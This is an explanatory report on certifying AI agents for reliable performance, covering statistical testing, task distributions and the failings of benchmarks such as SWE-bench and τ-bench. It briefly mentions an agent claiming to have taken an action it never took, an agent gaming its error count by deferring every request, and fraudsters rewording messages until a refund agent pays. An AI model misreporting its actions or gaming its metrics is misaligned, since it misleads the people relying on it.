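# Certifying AI systems for reliable performance on real tasks

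## What a performance certificate claims

A performance certificate is a third party's statement that a named AI system, used on a defined range of tasks, fails no more often than a stated limit. It also states how strong the evidence is. Independent bodies already certify products that carry the ENERGY STAR label and radio transmitters sold in the United States. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards agency, describes both cases. Certification has become pressing for AI because businesses now hand whole tasks to agents, which are AI systems that act through tools over several steps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one bank, BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents, and finds no published standard for stating in testable form what a deployed agent may do.

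### Certification and its neighbours

The vocabulary of certification comes from conformity assessment, the practice of checking things against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for its terms, classifies checks by who carries them out: the provider (first party), someone with a user's interest (second party), or an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest (third party). An attestation is a formal statement that something meets its requirements, and Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry based on the same standard, defines certification as attestation by a third party. Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee, which buyers may overlook.

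Testing is more limited than certification. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a test report supplies evidence but not an attestation. When a developer uses that report to declare that its product meets the requirements, it has made a supplier's declaration of conformity. Even if the tests were excellent or an outside laboratory ran them, only the developer vouches for the conclusion.

AI researchers use their own terms, which only partly overlap with these. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, while an audit examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor can therefore find that a company followed its safety procedures without learning how often its product fails. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that some researchers apply "audit" to the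 whole life of a system, but it uses the word only for examinations of the technology. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing systems. A benchmark score can be used to rank a system, but it doesn't establish any limit on the system's failures in use.

Even "certification" is sometimes used loosely. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes asking an agent the same question many times and using the answers to compute a single reliability number for that agent and task. Anyone with ordinary access to the agent, including its developer, can do this. In the standard's terms, the result is a measurement, which a certifier might then use. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, uses the stricter sense and treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite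 for certification.

### An agent that settles refunds

A shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a day might let an AI agent settle them. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and sends the money. An ordinary failure is refunding the wrong amount, while a serious one, such as paying a stranger or exposing a customer's data, causes harm that is large or irreversible.

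The shop wants to know the agent's failure rate, which is the probability that it fails on a request drawn at random from those it will receive. Probability here means a long-run share. At this shop, a failure rate of 1% means an average of about 100 failures a day, but it doesn't indicate which requests the agent will fail on.

Checking every request would take as much work as doing the task by hand, so a tester checks a random sample. In the simplest kind, every request has the same chance of selection. Nobody chooses which requests go in, because a tester who picks "typical" requests will tend to pick clear ones, and a developer has an incentive to pick clear ones too.

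Suppose the tester draws 1,000 requests and finds 12 wrong amounts. The observed rate is 1.2%, but another 1,000 requests from the same stream might have shown 8 errors, or 17. To allow for this variation, statisticians compute an upper limit for the true rate, which here is about 1.9% at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the limit they computed would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The shop should therefore plan for as many as 190 wrong refunds a day, although the observed rate suggests 120.

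### Why the rate has to be measured

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, hold that no argument from a system's design can establish how a learned function behaves. On this view, the shop can't skip the sampling on the grounds that the developer is competent, the training data were good, and the instructions tell the agent to check the customer's identity. In ordinary software, a person writes the function with a clear goal in mind and can sometimes prove it correct. A learned function is produced by optimising over a large body of data for a technical target that often differs from what the user wants. The outcome is usually predictable with two or three adjustable parameters, but with millions or billions, a slight change in the starting values can lead to a very different function, and the function may get one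 input wrong even though it handles three or four around it properly.

They illustrate this with a knife that has learned to cut by training on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. It fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly does not work outside the kitchen. A buyer needs to know how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private European household, and that estimate has to come from trials of that kind of use.

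Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has exceptions for simple functions and for functions whose requirements can be stated formally. These exceptions are narrow. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes exact calculations of failure probability for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. The calculations took hours, and on slightly larger problems they had not finished after 24 hours. A language model is far larger, and nobody has a formal specification of the right response to an angry customer's email.

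Nessler and colleagues draw from this three elements that any certificate must contain.

**A distribution that testers can sample.** The task distribution is the set of tasks the system will meet in use, together with how often each kind occurs. Nobody can write a formula for all possible refund requests, so the definition is a written procedure for drawing one random case at a time, clear enough that outsiders who know the trade would interpret it the same way. For the shop it might read "every request received through any channel between January and March, each with an equal chance of selection". The frequencies matter because a tester who tries each kind of request once gives a rare dispute over a gift card the same weight as the plain returns that make up most of the day's requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also requires that test cases match the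 application area in their proportions as well as covering it.

**Minimum performance derived from risk.** Engineers usually estimate how likely a fault is and take that likelihood as given. For a learned function, Nessler and colleagues instead use the risk analysis to set a target likelihood, which becomes the requirement. Overpaying by five euros and leaking an address would get different limits. Levy and Perl add that engineering alone cannot produce the number, and they want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability before any test. They compare it to a speed limit, which implies a decision about how many accidents are tolerable. The two positions are compatible, since a risk analysis can be used to estimate the harm from each failure but not to decide how much of it customers should bear. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*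 (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, suggests comparing the system with human performance where an absolute threshold is hard to define. That would give the shop a number quickly, but if its clerks made many mistakes, the agent could be allowed to make as many.

**A statistically valid test on independent samples.** The tester draws fresh cases from the distribution, runs the system on them and counts the failures. The test is valid only if no information about these cases has reached the training process, whether through the data or through what the engineers know, so a fixed test set will not do. Singapore AISI advises evaluators who find an unacceptable failure to have it fixed and to re-test until it is gone. This improves the system, but its developers have now seen those cases, so the repaired version needs a new sample before anyone can state its failure rate.

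All this comes from a position paper that reports no experiments. One of its three authors works for TÜV Austria, a company that sells AI certificates along these lines. The statistical core is textbook material and does not depend on the company's commercial interest. It is less clear whether such tests are practical. The paper acknowledges that many applications will need a large number of samples and that documenting the details is difficult even for advanced developers.

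A test on random cases also does not predict how well a system withstands someone who searches for its weak points. Nessler and colleagues point out that hostile inputs usually do not come from the distribution of normal use. This matters for refunds because a fraudster can reword his message until the agent pays. The certificate can cover fraud only at the frequency and skill present in the sampled requests. The certified rate may not hold once a wording that works has spread, so the shop needs separate security tests.

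### The system and the model inside it

Nessler and colleagues consider only the learned function and leave the software around it to classical certification. That division suits a program that classifies X-ray images better than it suits an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a language model with a harness and a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model act repeatedly and gives it access to tools. Many failures come from how these parts interact. Suppose the refund agent's lookup tool returns two customers with the same name, and the model picks the first, who is the wrong one. The refund then goes to the wrong person, even though the tool worked as intended and the model might do well on any test of language or arithmetic.

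Singapore AISI describes how the same weakness can cause different failures in different systems. A general-purpose model invents a historical fact; a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy; a more autonomous system processes the wrong refund or claims to have taken an action it never took. Evaluators should therefore test the system as its users encounter it, using an isolated copy with the real filters, memory and tool connections reproduced. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts judging a whole system from one component examined alone as an "abstraction error". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, likewise warns against assuming that a capable model makes an agent reliable.

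Hsu and colleagues therefore attach their proposed reliability profile to a deployment, which they identify by the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time when all this was in force. Credentials can matter as much as the model. If the refund agent is only allowed to draft payments for a clerk to approve, it cannot pay a stranger by itself, whatever mistakes the model makes.

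The obvious objection is cost, since a vendor that sells one agent to 500 shops would need 500 certificates. Hsu and colleagues would avoid some of this cost by reusing vendors' assessments and shared catalogues of tested capabilities across many profiles, although each deployed combination would still need its own profile. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. Neither position treats evidence about the model as a substitute for testing the agent at work.

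### The parts of a complete claim

Levy and Perl want a certificate to be falsifiable, so that a second tester using the same parameters can confirm or refute it. That requirement offers a practical way to decide what the certificate must contain. The figures below for the refund agent are invented.

| Part | What the certificate states | What the claim loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system | Model version, the shop's instructions, lookup and payment tools, filters, spending cap | Nobody can tell whether the agent now at work is the one that passed |
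| Task distribution | All refund requests to the shop, in the proportions in which they arrive | The rate has no reference, and easy requests could produce it |
| What counts as failure | An amount that departs from the refund policy; separately, a payment to the wrong person or a leak of customer data | Two graders can get different rates from the same records |
| Pass mark | At most 2% wrong amounts; at most one serious failure in 100,000 requests | The test gives a number and no verdict |
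| Confidence level | 95% for each limit | A lucky run of 20 tests looks like a clean run of 20,000 |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until a listed component or the stream of requests changes materially | An old result vouches for a different agent or a different trade |

An agent can lower its error count by deferring difficult requests to a person, and one that defers every request never refunds the wrong amount. The certificate must therefore state whether a deferral counts as a failure, or set a separate limit on deferrals. It must also name the grader, the person or program that decides whether a refund was right.

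A single pass mark for all failures would count minor and serious failures equally. An agent that fails on 0.5% of requests can be worse than one that fails on 1.5% if all 50 of its daily failures are payments to strangers. Hsu and colleagues guard against this with safety floors. A deployment that fails one gets no profile, however good its average performance.

The claim is also limited to inputs within the certified domain, as Levy and Perl stress, and the system needs some way to detect other inputs while it runs. If the shop starts selling plane tickets, the certified 2% doesn't apply to refunds for cancelled flights.

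Hsu and colleagues let a profile lapse at the end of a set period or on a material change, whichever comes first. Nessler and colleagues explain that a fixed period alone is not enough, because any change to a learned function can make it better on some inputs and worse on others, and only a new statistically valid test can show the net effect. The model's supplier can also make such a change, by replacing the model with a newer version while the shop's instructions, tools and refund policy stay the same.

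## Why a benchmark score is not a certificate

The benchmark scores that developers publish give the share of a fixed list of tasks that a system passed, according to the benchmark's own marking. A shop choosing a refund agent can use a score to estimate how often the agent will succeed at work only if the developers learned nothing from the list, the list has the same mix of tasks as the shop's work, and the marking is correct. There is now good evidence against all three assumptions, although defenders of benchmarks have a reply to each.

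### Test sets leak into development

Nessler and colleagues call certification by fixed test set a fallacy and trace it to academic habit. Researchers use public benchmarks to compare architectures and training algorithms, often with the training data fixed as well, so they learn about a method. A company selling a product wants one particular model to work, and it may use any trick that helps, including choosing training examples by hand. Once passing a known test set is worth money, nobody can rule out a leak. Even if nobody copies the test questions, an engineer who remembers which ones the last version missed can add training examples like them.

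That argument rested on principle in 2023, but evidence has since come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to elicit information about the task from three other models. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's model returned the problem's wording and the fix, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

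The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The obvious remedy is to keep the tasks secret or keep making new ones. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write in private. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends benchmarks that generate tasks from adjustable settings. A tester could then rename database fields or inject faults, and an agent would be less likely to find the answers online.

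Keeping test tasks secret and writing new ones both reduce leakage, but a secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who gets a score after every attempt, and keeps the changes that raise it, gradually fits the system to the hidden tasks without reading any of them. New tasks also introduce new mistakes. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, a manual review of all 580 generated tasks led to corrections in 101 of them.

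A certificate avoids the problem by requiring a fresh sample of tasks for every test. A benchmark can't easily do the same, because systems are simplest to compare when they all face the same tasks.

### The mix of tasks changes the score

Even a secret test can give the wrong accuracy rate. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. Its maker has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each pick 1,000 photographs.

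| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester's choice | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester's choice | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to Germany's dogs and cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers counted correctly and tested the same classifier, but one would report that the maker had kept the promise and the other that he had broken it. The classifier is right on 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the customer will see an accuracy of (3 × 85% + 4 × 95%) / 7, or 90.7%.

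Either tester could have reached that figure by keeping separate rates for dogs and cats and weighting them by the German proportions. The same method is the best defence of benchmarks on this point, because a shop can reweight the results to match its own mix of tasks if the publishers break them down by kind of task.

A shop can reweight benchmark results to match its own work only if it knows its proportions of each kind of task and the benchmark has enough tasks of each kind to give a usable rate. The tasks within each kind must also resemble the shop's, which is harder to check. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares two sets of programming tasks. In its sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier METR study, which used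 much harder tasks, the average was over 500. A buyer who reweighted by the label "code change" would treat both sets of tasks as equivalent.

Most benchmark designers don't try to match the mix of tasks that any particular business receives. *τ-Emotion-Bench* has 70 tasks from each of four industries, such as airlines and telecoms, and 50 from each of six others, such as banks and cinemas. That is a sensible way to compare agents across industries, but no business receives its work in those proportions.

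### Correct work marked wrong

The public benchmark closest to the refund agent is probably τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Its airline section has 50 tasks. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of them, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Princeton's HAL leaderboard entry *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. The leaderboard's entry for the reduced set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, also lists tasks that are impossible to complete because they refer to past dates.

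Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were markedly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong against a faulty answer key.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such error in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and to tell her the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also takes every expected action and leaves the database in the right state, but it fails because the answer key requires the figure 1,628, which includes the reservations she asked to cancel.

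Programming benchmarks mark code by running tests on it, and those tests can be faulty even though the method looks more objective. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the test code called a new function by name, so correct solutions failed if they named the function differently or did without it. Other tests checked for extra features, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests covering three.

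About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, are faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A buyer who took the remaining 19% as the model's failure rate might have been counting mostly faults in the tests.

Efforts to correct faulty test sets have been discouraging so far, even though models now help people find the faults. SWE-bench Verified was a corrected set, which OpenAI made by having three experts review each of 1,699 earlier problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

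### Poor work marked right

SWE-bench Pro also has faults that inflate scores. Some of its tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the models must be passing some of the broken ones through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

Many audits would miss bad work marked as a success because they start from failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the instructions that two language models used to review τ-bench's airline tasks. The first step is to stop if the benchmark has not marked the run as a failure, so the only scoring errors the review can find are in good work marked wrong.

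METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified as they would review real contributions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled its results by this baseline, so that a model with 34% approval counted as 50%.

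Even on that generous scale, the approval rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the program or failing to fix the reported bug.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. For a certificate, the gap matters less than its cause, which is that "passes the tests" and "good enough to merge" are different definitions of success. A buyer has to say which one the rate refers to. The 68% means that expert graders also disagree, so a certificate's statistics have to allow for that.

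METR's maintainers also reviewed failed patches from 27 tasks and found valid work on only one of the tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's results because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, not whether they had done so. A wrong patch will usually fail a bad test too, so METR's check could miss that test. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be more common.

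### Why rankings often survive

Benchmarks have a much better record when used to compare systems. They take little work to use, because someone has already written the tasks and the marking scheme, and they give every system the same tasks. If a faulty answer key lowers every system's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

The ranking of models by accuracy often holds on new data as well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, most of them to classify images. They plotted each model's accuracy on new samples from its training distribution against its accuracy on samples from a different distribution. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested again on a rebuilt version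 of it, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation.

This is a far stronger regularity than theory would suggest. The classical result is an upper limit on how much accuracy can change:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here D and D′ are the two distributions and d is a distance between them, such as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. In the dogs and cats example, the first tester's choice has 10% dogs and Germany has 42.9%, so the limit allows accuracy to change by 33 points, but it changes by only 3.3. The limit is too loose to predict the second accuracy, which Miller and colleagues' lines predict closely.

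They do so, however, only for someone who already knows where the line lies, and it is not the diagonal on which both accuracies would be equal. In symbols, with Φ⁻¹ as a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the pattern is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on D′) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on D) + b

To find a and b, someone has to test several systems on the new distribution. Without those tests, a shop can infer from a benchmark that one agent is probably better than another, but not that either fails on fewer than 2% of the shop's requests.

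### Where rankings break down

A benchmark's ranking of models can also fail to hold on new data. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples, using slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

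*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates it with a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many patients in the data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model will do well on any data in which tubes and collapsed lungs go together, but it may miss patients who have not yet received treatment.

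On this account, the straight lines appear because shortcuts that work on the training data also work on many popular test sets, so a model that relies on them does well on both. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues state that the pattern should disappear only when the misleading association reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can turn the relationship negative, so that the model with the better score does worse on the new data.

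Pooling test examples can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found coherent groups of examples in which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy breaks down, even though it holds for the whole set. A shop whose customers resemble one of those groups would be misled by the strong overall correlation.

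Salaudeen and colleagues dispute that the linear trends Miller and colleagues measured will appear wherever a model is used, though they do not dispute the measurements themselves. Stanford HAI grants that benchmarks work well most of the time, but a buyer cannot tell from a benchmark score whether theirs is one of those cases. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so it is only a rough guide to how agents will behave.

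### What a score can contribute

A shop with ten candidate agents can use benchmark scores to pick the two or three worth sampling properly. It should compare only scores obtained with the same surrounding software, or scaffolding. When the research institute Epoch AI upgraded the scaffolding and raised the limits on text length in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, the models' results improved significantly (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

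Benchmark results can also help design the certificate's test. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model they tried, which is a good reason to have graders check the amount on every sampled request.

The certificate might also list a benchmark score as background, with the date and the exact system that produced it. The score can't count towards the stated failure rate, because the benchmark's tasks are not a sample of the shop's own requests.

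## Specifying the distribution of tasks

Before a tester can sample a shop's refund requests, someone has to write down which requests are part of the shop's work and how often each kind arrives. An operational design domain sets the limits of the work, an operational profile adds the frequencies, and a technical distribution specifies how to draw a case.

### From boundaries to a sampling procedure

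An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system should work. Engineers use the term mostly for automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* quotes a definition from that field, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. For the refund agent, the domain might be requests in English or German, for up to €500, about orders less than 90 days old. A tester would know from this that a request in Portuguese doesn't belong in the test, but not how many disputes to include, so two testers can both stay inside the domain and report different failure rates.

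An operational profile lists the ways a system is used and gives each a probability. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) calls it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, defines it more strictly as a probability for every possible input. Nobody can list every input to a realistic program, so one practical method it gives is to divide the inputs into a manageable number of groups and give each group a probability.

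They also report Musa's experience at AT&T, where 20% of a telephone system's operations accounted for 90% of its use. Musa estimated that compiling a profile takes one person between a week and a year, and about two months for a typical project with ten developers. Those estimates are for software with a fixed set of operations. Profiling free-text requests may take longer, because someone has to read them to classify them.

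*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same step for neural networks in aviation. Anyone seeking approval for a network that spots other aircraft would have to list all the external conditions it may meet and the expected proportion of each.

The writer of a profile must also decide what counts as one input. Strigini and Littlewood advise treating a whole sequence as a single case when successive inputs are related. A customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a test case for the refund agent is a whole conversation, together with the state of the order database when it begins. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a set of background papers from the US National Academies, describes how to model use that unfolds in steps as a Markov chain, by listing the states a user can be in and the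 probability of each move between them. After a refusal, for instance, 60% of customers might give up, 30% might send a photograph and 10% might ask for a person.

Strigini and Littlewood point out that assigning a probability to each group doesn't determine which cases to draw within it. The group "partial refund" could include a clear email with an order number or three angry messages and a blurred photograph. The technical distribution, which Nessler and colleagues require, deals with this by describing how to draw one random case. When testers draw cases from real requests, each case comes with its own wording, spelling mistakes and attachments, so nobody has to list these or estimate how often they occur.

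Strigini and Littlewood had already allowed engineers to specify a trusted process for producing inputs, such as a simulator or a recording of earlier use, instead of stating probabilities. Nessler and colleagues expect the written procedure to be detailed. For a medical system, they would include the specification of the X-ray machine and the instructions for positioning patients. The shop would have to decide, for example, whether two emails about the same parcel count as one request.

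### Building a distribution for a railway

Sampling real cases is slow when they are rare or hard to label. Someone testing a train's obstacle detector, for example, may have to build scenes in a simulator, and then needs a model that generates each kind of scene with realistic frequency. Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations, and the extension assigns a probability to every combination of properties.

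The modeller begins by listing the entities and their attributes. The railway example has a track, roads that cross it, signals, stations, forests, weather, a train and some cars. A track belongs to a category, such as urban, freight or high-speed, and consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The modeller divides lengths and speeds into classes such as "short" or "fast", each covering a range of metres or kilometres per hour.

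The frequencies are then set separately for each attribute. In the example, 10% of tracks are urban and 40% carry freight, bends to the left and right are equally common, and each season has a probability of 25%. Such figures are comparatively easy to find, since weather offices and railway institutes can supply them one attribute at a time.

However, the separate frequencies of task attributes are not enough to specify the distribution, because attributes can be correlated. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that processes hospital patients, of whom 45% are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that draws the two attributes independently will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

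The modeller therefore has to describe the dependencies. Some are strict, such as the rule that it never snows in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as the temperature peaking around midday or high-speed lines having gentler bends than urban ones. In Wiesbrock's graphical notation, the modeller draws an arrow between two attributes, writes the rule beside it and can add a number for how loosely the rule holds.

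A program then computes the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination. Suppose 30% of days are cold and 10% have snow. If cold and snow were independent, 7% of days would be warm with snow. The rule sets that probability to zero, and the other three follow by subtraction.

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

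With more classes and a looser rule, many different tables have the same totals, and the program has to choose one. Let F(t) be the typical temperature at time t, and p(T, t) the probability of temperature T at that time. The program picks the table that makes

Σ p(T, t) × |T − F(t)|

as small as possible while keeping the published totals for temperature and for time of day. In other words, it puts as much probability as it can close to the expected curve. This is an optimal transport problem, for which standard tools exist. The noise setting then spreads some probability away from the curve, again without changing the totals, so fog at midday is rare but possible.

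The usual alternative, a Bayesian network written by hand, needs a conditional probability for every option given every option it depends on. If "rain" were split into "light rain" and "heavy rain", the modeller would have to revise many of these probabilities, whereas here the program recomputes them.

Finally, the tester uses the program to draw samples. The program might draw a track with five sections, the first short and curving left, and a car whose speed is "fast". It then picks a specific value from each range, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150. A simulator can turn the result into images.

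The model could include endless detail, since every car has a colour and every forest has a species of tree. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing a class until the system is likely to fail equally often on all cases within it. Once that holds, the choice of cases within the class no longer affects the result. For example, if the detector misses red and blue cars equally often, a wrong proportion of red cars doesn't matter. But if it tends to miss grey cars in fog, the model needs to include both colour and fog.

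The tester cannot know this before testing, because the rule depends on where the system fails. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody with realistic resources can systematically refine a model this way, and he recommends making the model as fine as possible. A finer model takes more work, because every new class needs a frequency and enough test cases to be informative. He reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of attributes regardless of how common they are.

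The railway model is still preliminary. Its cars do not slow down as they approach a crossing, many of its frequencies are uniform, and Wiesbrock leaves in-depth testing on a concrete AI system to later work. Even if the model were perfect, simulated images would still differ from camera images. Nessler and colleagues hold that valid testing relies on real data, and they accept some synthetic samples only with a precise mathematical justification for the particular system. A shop that receives thousands of real requests a day has little reason to simulate them, though it can still use the classes.

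### Reweighting a test with the wrong mix

Suppose 70% of the shop's 10,000 daily requests are simple returns, 25% are partial refunds and 5% are disputes. The agent does much worse on disputes than on the rest.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| Partial | 25% | 4% | 100 |
| Disputed | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 2.7% | 270 |

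A tester who tries to be fair by drawing 300 simple requests, 300 partial ones and 300 disputes would expect 3, 12 and 60 failures respectively. That is 75 failures in 900, or 8.3%, which is about three times too high. A developer who used 95% simple requests, 4% partial ones and 1% disputes would report a failure rate of 1.3%, and the agent would pass a 2% limit that it exceeds in actual use.

The tester can correct either result in the same way as the test on cats and dogs, by weighting the failure rate for each kind, or stratum, by that kind's share of real requests:

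overall rate = Σ (share of stratum in use × failure rate in stratum)

For the test with equal thirds, this gives 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.7%. A tester may deliberately oversample the dangerous cases, as long as the weights correct for this.

Reweighting also changes the uncertainty, and Wiesbrock warns that the tester must recalculate it. In the equal-thirds test, one more failure among the simple requests raises the weighted failure rate by 0.23 percentage points, while one more among the disputes raises it by less than 0.02. That rate therefore depends heavily on a few failures among the simple requests.

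The weights also have to be right. If disputes rose to 10% of requests and simple returns fell to 65%, the rate would be 3.65%, even though the agent had not changed.

A second shop can use the first shop's results if it has the failure rate for each stratum. Strigini and Littlewood recommend the same calculation for a system that moves to a new environment, provided that its reliability in each mode of use stays the same. A clothes shop with 50% simple requests, 45% partial ones and 5% disputes could expect a failure rate of 3.3%. This condition is demanding for an agent, because a partial refund on a dress may be harder to judge than one on a book.

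### Whose tasks count

Shops that use the same agent receive different requests, and the differences between users are far greater for a general-purpose system. Strigini and Littlewood note that operating systems have very different profiles, and therefore different reliability, from one user to another. They suggest testing word processors and spreadsheets against an "average" user but warn that such a user may not exist.

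They recommend choosing between average and separate profiles based on the decision being made. If a manufacturer installs a control system in many plants, an authority licensing one dangerous plant needs the rate for that plant, but estimating total losses across all plants requires only the average. For a new plant about which nothing is known, the average is the best guess, and the rate at the worst existing plant is a more cautious one.

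Even the average failure rate depends on what the weights represent. For example, a vendor might supply one refund agent to eleven customers. One is a large marketplace that sends 9,000 requests a day, with refunds averaging €20, and the agent fails on 1% of them. The other ten are furniture shops that each send 100 requests a day, with refunds averaging €400, and the agent fails on 6% of them. Within each business, failures are equally likely for large and small refunds.

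| Weighting | What the figure means | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | Share of all requests that fail | 1.5% |
| By economic value | Share of refund money involved in failures | 4.4% |
| By user | Average of the eleven customers' own rates | 5.5% |

All three figures are correct. Weighting by frequency gives the expected number of failures, but the heaviest users dominate the result. Weighting by value is useful to a vendor who has to cover the losses, but it counts one €400 refund as much as twenty of €20, however badly those twenty customers needed the money. In a general-purpose assistant, it would favour paid office work over a medical question from a user of the free version. Weighting by user comes closest to what a randomly chosen customer will experience, although a customer with three requests a year then counts as much as one with thousands. Which of these matters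 most can't be decided statistically, so the certificate has to state which weights were used.

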